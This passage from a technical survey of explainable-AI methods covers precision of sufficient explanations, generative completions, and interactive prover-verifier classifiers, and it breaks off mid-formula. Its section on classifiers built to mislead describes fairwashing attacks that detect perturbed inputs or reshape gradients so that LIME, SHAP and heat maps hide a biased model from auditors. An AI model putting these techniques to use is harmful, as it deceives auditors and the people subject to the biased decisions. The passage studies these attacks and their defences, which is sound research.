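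These experiments covered neural networks trained on 16 public tables, with 12 to 1,652 yes/no features after conversion. For each network they explained ten instances with five weights at σ = 1. The table shows averages for five of the eight classification tasks. The bound is the fidelity error of the solver-based method multiplied by 4.79, without any allowance for sampling:

| Dataset | Fidelity error | Bound on relevance error | Measured relevance error | Same for LIME |
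|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.51 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.73 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Musk | 0.127 | 0.61 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 1.09 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

The measured errors are much lower than the bound. On Nomao, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. For these classifiers, the evidence that the explanations are precise comes from measurements on samples, not from the theorem. On the eight regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, the fidelity errors were at most 0.024 and the bound is more informative.

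LIME had a higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last, although its fidelity error was often lower. In all 160 cases, its linear function did not match the model's output for the instance being explained. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, more data did not help LIME, and their two methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The faster method took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation. The solver-based one could prove its explanation was the best on every dataset with up to 69 features, but on almost none of those with more.

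All of these errors are measured on the artificial neighbourhood. The conversion splits a numerical attribute such as income into up to four bands, each with its own yes/no feature. If these features change independently, many of the sampled people belong to two income bands at once, or to none. Koriche and colleagues leave it to future work to drop the independence assumption and follow the real data more closely.

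### Drawing samples that obey stated rules

Shrotri and colleagues' tool, CLIME, can exclude such impossible people. The user writes the rules as a logical formula, and a sampler based on SAT techniques draws inputs that satisfy it. Some samplers give every permitted input exactly the same probability. Faster ones keep each probability within a factor of 1 + ε of that uniform value, which changes an estimated proportion by at most the same factor. CLIME then fits a linear model to the samples, as LIME does.

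One example uses records of a bank's marketing calls. The rules require, for instance, that a student is unmarried and under 35, and that a client has no earlier contacts if and only if the time since the last contact is undefined. Without the rules, the five most important features for one client included the number of earlier contacts, their outcome and the time since the last one. With the rules, the number of calls in the current campaign and whether the client had a loan replaced the first two of these.

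Shrotri and colleagues also estimate how often the linear model and the classifier agree on permitted inputs. The user chooses the estimate's maximum relative error and its confidence level. If the agreement is clearly below an acceptable level, the procedure stops early, because a bad explanation can be rejected without an exact figure.

The same samplers could measure precision. Adding the partial input to the formula as another rule makes every sample match it, so a few hundred samples are enough even if the partial input is very rare. Under the first bank's rule that every overdue customer goes on the watchlist, "not on the watchlist" has precision 1 instead of 3/4.

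That figure still treats all permitted customers as equally common. The samplers can also use unequal weights, but someone has to supply them, which for real data requires knowing D. Sampling can therefore certify precision on real inputs only if the data contain many matches or if one can generate matches with the right frequencies. For a patch of a photograph, the data contain no matches, and no formula separates realistic completions from noise. Researchers have trained generative models to produce such completions, but Wäldchen and colleagues know of no method that bounds how far such a model is from the true distribution.

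## How are generative models used to fill in the missing features?

When a patch of a photograph occurs only once in the data, a generative model can supply the matching inputs that are missing. The model learns from the data how features go together. Given a partial input z, it then draws values for the missing features from its estimate of their conditional distribution. An explanation method draws m such completions x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾, runs the classifier on each and averages the results:

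estimated precision = (1/m) · (number of completions with f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = f(v)).

Many classifiers first output a number, such as the probability of a class, and only then choose the class. Averaging that number gives the expected output,

E[ f(x) | z ⊆ x ] ≈ (1/m) · ( f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ᵐ⁾) ),

which Shapley values need for every set of features.

Every completion contains z, so there are always enough matching samples, but the precision is estimated under the model's distribution rather than D. In the bank example, only new customers have overdue payments, and Anchors estimated a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.5. A generative model that has learned this link fills in "overdue" for half of the completions and gives an estimate of 0.5, but a model that has missed it gives 0.95 again, with an equally narrow confidence interval.

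### Statistical models for tables

For tables with a few numerical columns, classical statistics offers simple models. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) uses them to compute Shapley values. The first model assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, so a standard formula gives the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Suppose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. If x₁ = 2, the model draws x₂ from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. The usual implementation of SHAP would ignore x₁ and draw x₂ from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

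Drawing the missing features from a conditional model instead of independently can change an explanation considerably. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the instance (2, 0), independent sampling gives Shapley values of 2 and 0, while the conditional model gives 2.9 and −0.9. The second feature's score is negative because x₂ = 0 is much lower than one would expect from x₁ = 2.

If the columns are far from normal, a second model (a Gaussian copula) converts each one to a normal scale, does the same calculation there and converts the results back. A third model makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each training row a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the row's distance from the instance on the fixed features, and copies the missing values from the rows with the largest weights. This amounts to counting approximate matches, with σ setting the tolerance. If σ is small, there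 may be very few rows close enough to count, and if it is very large, z has almost no effect.

The third model, which uses weighted rows, has the same shortage of matches as plain counting. Aas and colleagues found that it worked very well when only a few features were fixed, but that the first two models did better when more were fixed. They therefore also combine the models, using weighted rows for up to three fixed features and one of the other models for more than three.

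Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) tested their methods on simulated data with 3 and 10 features, because the true Shapley values are known only when the data distribution is known, which it isn't for real data. In the simplest test, with a linear model and normal features, drawing features independently worked well when the features were independent, but every conditional method did better when they were correlated. They report that their methods also outperformed TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree ensembles. In a follow-up, *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) acknowledge weaknesses in the earlier models and propose a more flexible family of models.

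### Shapley values on the data manifold

Real data often fill only a thin part of the feature space, called the data manifold. The lengths and weights of a shellfish, for example, all increase with its overall size. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call Shapley values "off-manifold" if the missing features are drawn without regard to z, and "on-manifold" if they are drawn conditional on z.

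One of their experiments shows how off-manifold values can produce wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the rest, the first five features are readings of the opposite bit, which makes these points outliers. A detector learned to identify the outliers without error, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the first five features. The off-manifold explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different points creates new outliers, which the detector also flags. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The researchers knew the exact conditional distribution, so the experiment supports the on-manifold definition but does not test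 a learned model.

For real data, they train a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. A second encoder learns to guess the code from a partial input. To complete z, the method draws a code from the second encoder and decodes it.

Frye and colleagues also describe a way to avoid generating anything. They hide random sets of features in real inputs and train a network to predict f(x) from the remaining ones. If the training minimises the squared error, the best possible prediction is exactly the expected output given z. The table shows the squared error of each approach on real test data:

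| Data | Features drawn without regard to z | VAE | Direct prediction | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census incomes | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The error cannot reach zero, because part of an input doesn't fully determine f(x). The drug data have only ten yes/no features, so the researchers could find the best possible error by counting matches. The VAE closed about half the gap between the crude method's error and this optimum, and direct prediction closed 97% of it. On the other datasets, nobody knows how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

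Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier. But it produces no completions for a person to inspect, and it requires a new network for every classifier, whereas one VAE works for all classifiers that use the same data. The same approach could estimate precision if the network were trained to predict whether f(x) belongs to the instance's class. Its measured error would still be an average over many partial inputs, which does not bound the error for the partial input in a particular explanation.

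### Inpainting images

An inpainter is a generative model that fills in missing parts of an image to fit the rest. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use one to search for a small region that supports the classifier's decision. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel its own probability of being kept. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random set of pixels to keep, according to these probabilities.
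2. Let the inpainter fill in the rest, and run the classifier on the result.
3. Adjust the probabilities to raise the score of the original class while keeping fewer pixels.

FIDO outputs a map of the final probabilities. It maximises the average log-odds of the class and does not check whether a region reaches a precision threshold δ.

To evaluate a map, Chang and colleagues cropped the image to the highlighted region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. On 50,000 photographs, FIDO scored −0.021 with the best inpainter, 0.433 with a VAE, and between 0.73 and 0.84 with blur, random colours or the average colour. Since only the filling changed, the improvement is due to the inpainter. The maps were poor at locating whole objects, with an error rate of 57%, against 47% for always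 guessing a box in the centre. They reply that FIDO looks for small informative regions, which this test does not measure.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows that the way missing features are filled in affects the classifier's output. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still named the right species. It did so for 26% of the images when they blurred the bird, because its outline remained visible, for 13% when they painted it grey, and for 9% when they inpainted it. Grey areas also lead to unrelated labels. When LIME greyed out random parts of photographs, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the results as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a type of mushroom.

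However, the same inpainter failed when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and removed the background. It pasted feathers and beaks into the empty area, since its developers had trained it to fill holes in a scene, not to invent a scene around an object. This is a serious problem for sufficient explanations, which keep a few features and let all the others vary. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore look for the smallest region whose replacement removes the class, which resembles a contrastive explanation. Chang and colleagues had also tried that and rejected it, because there are many meaningless ways to push a classifier from one class towards any of 999 others. Both objections seem right, because keeping only a small region makes the inpainter's task harder, while deleting one makes it easier to exploit quirks of the classifier.

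Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainter to three older methods and report more accurate maps for all of them, though some of the gains were small. Their best method located objects with an error of 24.0%, compared with 29.4% for the method it builds on. Most of that improvement came from simplifying the search, since a version without the inpainter already reached 24.4%.

These inpainters are several years old, and current image generators produce much more convincing pictures. Estimating precision also requires variety, however. If a generator always puts a duck on a lake, every completion may look real, but their average leaves out ducks on grass.

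### Probabilistic circuits

Some generative models allow exact calculation instead of sampling. A probabilistic circuit starts with a simple distribution for each feature and combines these in two ways. A product treats groups of features as independent, and a sum mixes several distributions with fixed weights. If 20% of the bank's customers are on the watchlist, regardless of their other features, its customers fit a circuit with two parts:

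| Weight | New | Overdue | On the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | always | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | never | never | 20% |

Replacing a feature's factor with 1 leaves that feature open. The probability of "new and not on the watchlist" is 0.1 · 1 · 0.8 = 0.08, and with "overdue" added it is 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.04, so half of these customers are overdue. Each calculation takes one pass through the circuit, even if the circuit has many layers. Algorithms can learn both the circuit's structure and its weights from data.

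Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, combine such circuits with tree ensembles. Precision remains hard to compute exactly, because it depends on which side of a threshold the classifier's output falls for each completion. They point out that this is NP-hard even if both the distribution and the classifier are naive Bayes models. The expected output is easier to compute, since the average of a sum of trees is the sum of their averages. They therefore search for the set of at most k features with the highest expected output, and break ties in favour of the more probable partial input.

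A high expected output also guarantees some precision. Suppose the classifier chooses the instance's class when its output is at least T, and no completion of z has an output above U. Let E be the expected output and p the precision. Completions in the instance's class contribute at most U each, and the others contribute less than T, so E ≤ U·p + T·(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p ≥ (E − T) / (U − T).

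With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an expected output of 0.9 guarantees a precision of at least 0.8. An expected output of 0.6 guarantees only at least 0.2, although the precision would be 1 if every completion had an output of 0.6.

In one experiment, the classifier had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. Anchors had a precision target of 0.95 but averaged 0.66. The circuit-based method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. Wang and colleagues estimated precision for both methods from 10,000 completions generated by the circuit itself. This favours their method, because Anchors had optimised its rules for a different distribution. The 0.99 also applies to digits generated by the circuit rather than to real handwriting.

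On census data with 11 features, the smallest AXps had 4.3 features on average, but two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95. Anchors did as well as the circuit-based method here, with a precision of 0.98 from two features.

Even when the calculation is exact, the circuit may not match the data. A circuit that consists of a single product treats all features as independent, so for the bank it would calculate the same wrong precision that Anchors estimated. Wang and colleagues state that they assume an accurate model of the features in their definitions.

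### A classifier that chooses its own questions

The methods so far explain an existing classifier, whereas Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, build one whose decisions come with their own explanations. The classifier predicts a class using only the answers to a series of simple questions about the input. Each question is the one whose answer has the highest mutual information with the class, given the answers so far. Geman and Jedynak introduced this strategy, called information pursuit, in 1996.

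If all eight kinds of bank customer are equally common and the class is the bank's decision, the best first question is whether the customer is on the watchlist. The answer provides 0.55 bits on average. For customer v the answer is "no", and "new?" and "overdue?" then tie as the best next question, at 0.31 bits each. If "overdue?" comes next, the answer "no" determines the decision, and the two answers correspond to the AXp {2,3}. If "new?" comes next, a third question is needed, and the explanation contains a redundant answer. The strategy chooses each question by how informative its answer is on average, before the answer for this customer is known.

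Once a few questions about an image have been answered, hardly any training images match all the answers, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues train a VAE to estimate the probabilities. They draw latent codes that fit the answers so far by repeatedly nudging a code towards higher probability and adding random noise. They use these codes to compute, for each class, the probability of each answer to each remaining question. After each answer, they update the class probabilities using Bayes' rule.

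In one run, the image is a handwritten 6 and each question reveals a patch of 3×3 pixels:

1. The first patch is near the centre, as it is for every image. It contains a vertical piece of a stroke, and most of the probability moves to the digit 1.
2. The second patch, about three pixels lower, contains a horizontal stroke. This all but rules out a 1, and the probability moves to 2, 3, 6 and 8.
3. Two more patches separate these four digits, and the probability of a 6 rises above 90%.

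For photographs of birds, the questions are about attributes such as the colour of the belly. Five answers narrowed one bird down from 200 species to four, and after nine the classifier was 99% sure that it was a great crested flycatcher. The table shows averages for each dataset, with the best accuracy of ordinary classifiers that Chattopadhyay and colleagues knew of or trained themselves in 2022:

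| Dataset | Questions asked | Accuracy | Accuracy with all questions answered | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5.2 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 12.9 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14.5 | 85.6% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 14.7 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| HuffPost (news topics) | 199.3 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 86.5% |

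Stopping early lowers accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Restricting the classifier to simple questions lowers it much more for news topics, because asking whether single words occur ignores word order.

The answers are always sufficient for this classifier's decision, like a weak AXp, and this logical guarantee does not depend on the VAE. Any input with the same answers leads to the same questions and the same class, apart from randomness in the sampling. For the birds, a neural network computes the answers from the photograph's pixels, and the guarantee covers only the step from those answers to the class.

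The VAE's probabilities do matter for whether the class is correct. On the first three datasets, the question counts are for a rule that stops asking at 99% confidence. If the accuracies are for the same rule, as they probably are, the classifier was wrong 3% to 14% of the time, while the VAE's probabilities implied an error rate of about 1%.

The strategy is also not guaranteed, in general, to ask close to the fewest possible questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this an open problem, except when every yes/no question about the input is allowed and the input determines the class. In that case, the strategy needs on average at most one more question than the optimum.

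### Choosing questions without a generative model

Learning a full generative model is often infeasible for complicated data. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains two networks together. One uses the answers so far to pick the next question, and the other predicts the class from the answers. Training rewards questions that bring the predicted class probabilities closer to those based on the whole input.

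Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the best possible solution to this training problem always picks the question with the highest mutual information. The network can then choose a question without computing the mutual information for every candidate. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) applies the method to questions that the language model GPT-3 proposes and CLIP answers. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) extends the method to learn the set of questions too.

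The proof covers only the best possible solution and does not show how close a trained network comes to it. With a generative model, users can compare the information in the chosen question with that in every rejected one, and estimate the precision of any partial input, at least relative to the model's distribution. Without one, they have no distribution from which to compute these figures. They can still check the predicted probabilities against labelled data, for instance by counting how often the predicted class is right when the network assigns it a probability of 99%, but the result is an average over many inputs. The logical guarantee remains, because the second network still predicts from the answers alone.

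## How much must the generative model be trusted?

Let Q be the distribution that a generative model has learned. The possible gap between the precision under Q and the true precision under D depends on how much the two distributions differ and how rare the partial input is.

Total variation is a standard measure of the difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as "the customer is new and overdue". Suppose this gap is at most t. For a partial input z, let a be the true probability that an input contains z and has the instance's class, and let b be the true probability that it contains z and has another class. Let a′ and b′ be the same probabilities under the model. The true precision is p = a/(a + b), where a + b = P(z), and the model's precision is q = a′/(a′ + b′). By the definition of q, (1 − q)a′ = qb′, so

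p − q = [ (1 − q)a − qb ] / P(z) = [ (1 − q)(a − a′) − q(b − b′) ] / P(z).

Neither a − a′ nor b − b′ can exceed t in size, and the weights 1 − q and q add up to 1. Therefore

|p − q| ≤ t / P(z).

With t = 0.01, the model's precision is off by at most 0.02 for a partial input that half of all inputs contain, and by at most 0.1 if one input in ten contains it. If only one input in 1,000 contains it, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because precision always lies between 0 and 1.

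In the bank example, suppose half of the customers are new, regardless of their other features, and 40% of the customers not on the watchlist have an overdue payment. The bank flags the 20% of these customers who are both new and overdue, so "not on the watchlist" has precision 0.8. If the generative model has learned an overdue rate of 2%, the estimated precision is 0.99, and "not on the watchlist" wrongly counts as an explanation at δ = 0.95.

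Anyone who compared the model with the bank's records would notice such a large error, but could miss the same error in a small group. Suppose the model makes this error only for one small branch and is exact everywhere else, and the branch's customers who are not on the watchlist make up one in 1,000 of all customers. The total variation is then only 0.001 · 0.38 = 0.00038, but the model still gives 0.99 instead of 0.8 for the partial input "this branch, not on the watchlist".

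For a fixed set of features, the error in precision averages at most 2t over random inputs, so large errors can't be common. With t = 0.01, for example, the error exceeds 0.1 for at most a fifth of inputs. But most explanation methods choose a different set for each instance and favor sets with a high estimated precision, which makes them more likely to pick a set whose precision the model overestimates.

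### Too little correlation, or too much

Wäldchen and colleagues describe how a wrong distribution can spoil the explanation of an image. Filling in pixels independently ignores that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose we take a completely black image, keep the pixels inside the outline of a cat and fill the rest with random noise. The outline becomes visible, and a classifier may recognise a cat. A method that searches for a few pixels with a high score for "cat" can therefore find a cat in an image that contains none. Completions from the true distribution would probably be black too, so the outline would not be visible.

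A generative model can have the opposite fault, especially if it is trained on the same data as the classifier. Suppose every ship in the data is on water, and the classifier responds only to water. If an explanation method keeps only the ship, the model fills in the rest of the image with water. The classifier then outputs "ship" every time, so the ship seems to determine the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues give a similar example with horse photographs that carry a source tag. The model adds the tag to every image of a horse, which hides that the classifier responds only to the tag.

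Whether the precision itself is wrong depends on which images D covers. If D covers only images like the training data, the ship has a precision of 1, and the mistake is to conclude that the classifier recognises ships, as in the postcode problem. If D covers all photographs of ships, and 10% of them show a ship in a dry dock, the true precision is 0.9. The generative model still gives an estimate of 1 because its training data contained no such photograph.

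Independent filling would expose this classifier, because a ship surrounded by noise has no water around it. An auditor can therefore learn something by trying both kinds of filling, but a low score on noisy images may only mean that the classifier handles noise badly.

### Classifiers built to mislead

The errors so far were accidental, but someone with a biased classifier can also exploit the difference between real and artificial inputs on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined a biased rule f, an innocent rule ψ and a detector of artificial inputs:

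e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To train the detector, they perturbed rows of data in the way LIME or SHAP does and taught a random forest to tell the perturbed rows from the originals. The biased rule used nothing but race or gender, and the innocent rule used one or two features chosen to look harmless. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 communities in the United States and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, using one innocent feature. The last two columns show how often the disguised classifier agreed with the biased rule on real rows:

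| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the full 0.42 shifted to the innocent feature. The attack on SHAP was less complete, and with two innocent features it succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. It also changed real decisions, since the disguised classifier disagreed with the biased rule on a quarter of the communities.

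Slack and colleagues then varied the quality of the detector, measured by an F1 score between 0 and 1. LIME was very vulnerable once the score exceeded 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but the attack hid race completely only when the detector was very accurate. When the detector could not distinguish perturbed rows from real ones, both tools ranked race as the most important feature. So this attack depends on off-distribution inputs, and a good enough generator would stop it. Researchers are looking for ways to defend LIME and SHAP themselves, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

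How good the generative model must be again depends on how rare the partial input is. If the disguised classifier switches to the innocent rule on a share ε of real inputs, it does so on at most a share ε + t of inputs drawn from the model. But among completions of a single partial input z, the share can be as high as (ε + t)/Q(z), so the attack can still work when z is rare.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, attack explanations that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a column for tax, which is always 40% of income, and changes the score to

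0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − tax).

The last term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, compared with 0.9 for gender, so the decision seems to depend on the applicant's finances.

Anders and colleagues prove that this is possible for any classifier with bounded gradients. If the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, in a space with n features, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on the data but has almost any gradients one chooses. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the chosen gradients is at most d/n, which is small if the features are strongly interdependent. In experiments on three image datasets, they retrained networks so that the explanations showed the number 42. The similarity to this target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and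 accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

Anders and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. For simple images, they estimated the surface from each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they had to train an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The corrected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked similar, and attacks aimed directly at the corrected explanations had much less effect. The researchers still consider the method computationally demanding and difficult to apply to larger images.

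Realistic completions would also defeat the tax trick, but they would have to be extremely accurate. If the tax in a completion is off by 0.01, the score shifts by 10, more than five times the difference in score between a man and a woman. If none of a model's completions obeys the tax rule exactly, the total variation t is 1, the maximum, even if the completions look perfect.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three well-known image networks with a penalty on the explanation, which changed the networks' heat maps. One attack made the maps highlight the edge of the picture instead of the object. It succeeded against Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, on 82% to 97% of 10,000 images, depending on the network. Another attack was meant to swap the maps for elephants and fire engines. It worked for about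 95% of test images on one network but failed completely on another. The attacks lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

Heo and colleagues tested whether manipulation had changed the evidence one of the networks used or only its explanation, by altering pixels in order of importance. The pixels highlighted in the original map mattered about equally to the network before and after manipulation, whereas those in the new map mattered less than randomly chosen ones, so the new explanation was wrong. These heat maps don't use generated completions, so a better generator would help only if users switched to a method that uses one.

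Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, trained networks so that small changes in a sensitive feature affected their outputs as little as possible. This made six explanation methods understate the feature's importance. For gender in census data, the average rank went from 4.5 to 12.0 with SHAP and from 4.4 to 10.6 with LIME, where a higher number means less important. But the training also changed 7% to 19% of predictions on test data from four datasets, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. Some networks became fairer and others less fair, with no consistent pattern.

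The manipulated networks were still more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they kept using it. A network can do this by giving different answers for men and women while keeping its output constant near each of the two gender values. The output then changes only between those values, where there are no real records. A network can also infer gender from other columns, such as "husband". Small changes to the gender column then have no effect, but the decisions may still discriminate.

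Frye and colleagues tested whether a learned model can expose a hidden feature of this kind. They retrained a census classifier to suppress its dependence on sex, and 98.5% of its predictions stayed the same. When they drew missing features without regard to the known ones, the average Shapley value of sex dropped to zero. When they used a generative model to fill in the missing features, the explanations of the original and retrained classifiers were similar. This is good evidence that an imperfect generator can defeat at least some attacks. However, such explanations depend only on how the classifier behaves on realistic inputs, so they cannot show whether it uses the sex column or infers sex from other columns.

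Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, attributes manipulations of this kind to inexact modelling of the conditional distribution. This explanation fits the attack on LIME and SHAP well, but fits the attacks on gradients less well because gradient methods don't model a distribution.

### What can be checked

For photographs, nobody can compute t, but there are several partial checks on a generative model. One is its held-out likelihood, the average log-probability that it gives to real inputs it has not seen in training. If one model scores higher than another, it is closer to D as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. A standard inequality then limits the total variation:

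t ≤ √(KL/2).

To guarantee t ≤ 0.01 in this way, KL must be at most 0.0002. But computing KL requires the score of a perfect model, which is unknown for real data. The score is also insensitive to rare errors. The mistake about the small branch lowers it by just 0.0009 (using natural logarithms).

An auditor can also train a detector to tell generated inputs from real ones, as Slack and colleagues did for the attack. On an equal mixture of the two, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + t)/2. If t is 0.01, this is 50.5%, and measuring accuracy to within half a percentage point takes about 38,000 test inputs. An auditor whose detector succeeds has proved that the model is wrong, but failure is only weak evidence that the model is right, because a better detector might succeed.

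Calibration is a more relevant test for explanations. The auditor hides a random set of features in each of many held-out inputs and uses the model to estimate the probability of each class from the remaining features. Across the cases where the model gives a class a probability of about 95%, the classifier should assign that class to about 95% of the complete inputs. Because the test averages over many different partial inputs, none has to occur twice, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

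This check also fails for the features that an explanation method selects. The method uses the whole instance to pick features that support its class, so the instance is not a random example of the inputs that contain those features. Its class will agree with the explanation even if most other inputs with those features belong to a different class. To test the precision of the selected features, the auditor needs other inputs that contain them, but these are missing.

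Comparing several generators can reveal errors too. If two models give precisions of 0.85 and 0.95 for the same partial input, at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. If the precisions match, both may still contain the same error, particularly if the models were trained on the same images. Training the generator on data from another source helps with quirks of one collection, such as the tag on the horse photographs, but not with gaps in both collections, such as a lack of ships in dry docks. If the new source has a different distribution, the precision refers to that distribution instead.

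None of these checks limits the error for every partial input, because there are far too many partial inputs. A table with 30 yes/no features has about 206 trillion, each with its own conditional distribution. Wäldchen points out that comparing a model with the true distributions would take many samples for each of many partial inputs, more than even the largest datasets contain. Where the data contain enough matching inputs to check the model's precision, one can count those inputs instead of using the model.

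### Is an imperfect model better than independence?

One can reply that independent drawing is also a model of the data, and usually a worse one. The evidence supports this on average. In Frye and colleagues' tests on real data, the generative model had a lower error than independent drawing on all four datasets. Independent drawing also gave one shellfish measurement a large negative average Shapley value, as if the classifier would be more accurate without it.

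But a learned model with a lower average error can be worse for some partial inputs. If 40% of the bank's customers on the watchlist and 40% of those off it are overdue, independent filling gives the correct precision of 0.8, while the faulty model gives 0.99. The inpainter that pasted feathers and beaks around a bird is a more realistic example.

Developers who want to find mistakes in their own classifier have good reason to use a learned model if its average error is lower, because they can look at many explanations and nobody is trying to mislead them. An auditor can't rely on averages in the same way, because the company under audit may look for the cases where the generator is weakest. If the company can run the auditor's generator, it can train a detector to recognize its completions, as Slack and colleagues did with the perturbations of LIME and SHAP. Keeping the generator secret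 makes this harder, but then the company can't check the auditor's figures.

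## Why do interactive classifiers need both a helpful and a deceptive prover?

If a partial input has low precision, many inputs from other classes contain it too. Estimating their number requires either plenty of matching data or a model of the distribution. In an interactive classifier, a deceptive prover instead searches inputs from the wrong class for partial inputs that could pass as evidence, and researchers measure how often it succeeds. The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s.

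### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier has limited computing power and no reason to trust the prover. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding the factors takes some work, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits no known method is fast enough. But if the prover sends 83, the verifier can confirm with one division that 8,051 = 83 · 97. If the number were prime, no message from the prover would pass this check.

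*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the two standard requirements for a verifier. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no". In a Merlin-Arthur protocol, the all-powerful Merlin sends a single message, and Arthur checks it using random numbers, with a small chance of error.

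In an interactive classifier, the message is a partial input, usually called a feature, and Arthur must name the input's true class without seeing the rest. Completeness here is how often Arthur names the right class when a helpful prover chooses the feature, and soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class when a deceptive prover chooses it. Anyone with labelled test inputs and the two provers can measure both rates.

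The helpful prover is necessary because Arthur would be perfectly sound but useless if he never named a class. Researchers recognised the need for a deceptive prover only after classifiers without one had failed.

Provers and verifiers are also used for a different problem, checking that a server has run a model correctly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider a client who gets answers from a large model in the cloud and cannot tell whether the server used that model. Cryptographic proofs can verify this, but producing one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation. For a language model with up to 13 billion parameters, a proof takes about 15 minutes. Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. The server commits to the value of every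 neuron, and the client recomputes only the neurons along a random path from the output back to the input.

Such a proof could expose a company that shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for its customers, but it doesn't show which features mattered. The bank could prove that it had computed f(1,0,0) = 0 correctly, and the customer still wouldn't know that the payment record and the watchlist entry were enough to determine the decision.

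### A helpful selector alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A generator reads the whole review and selects a few words, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. The generator is thus a helpful prover and the encoder a verifier. Training minimises

cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches),

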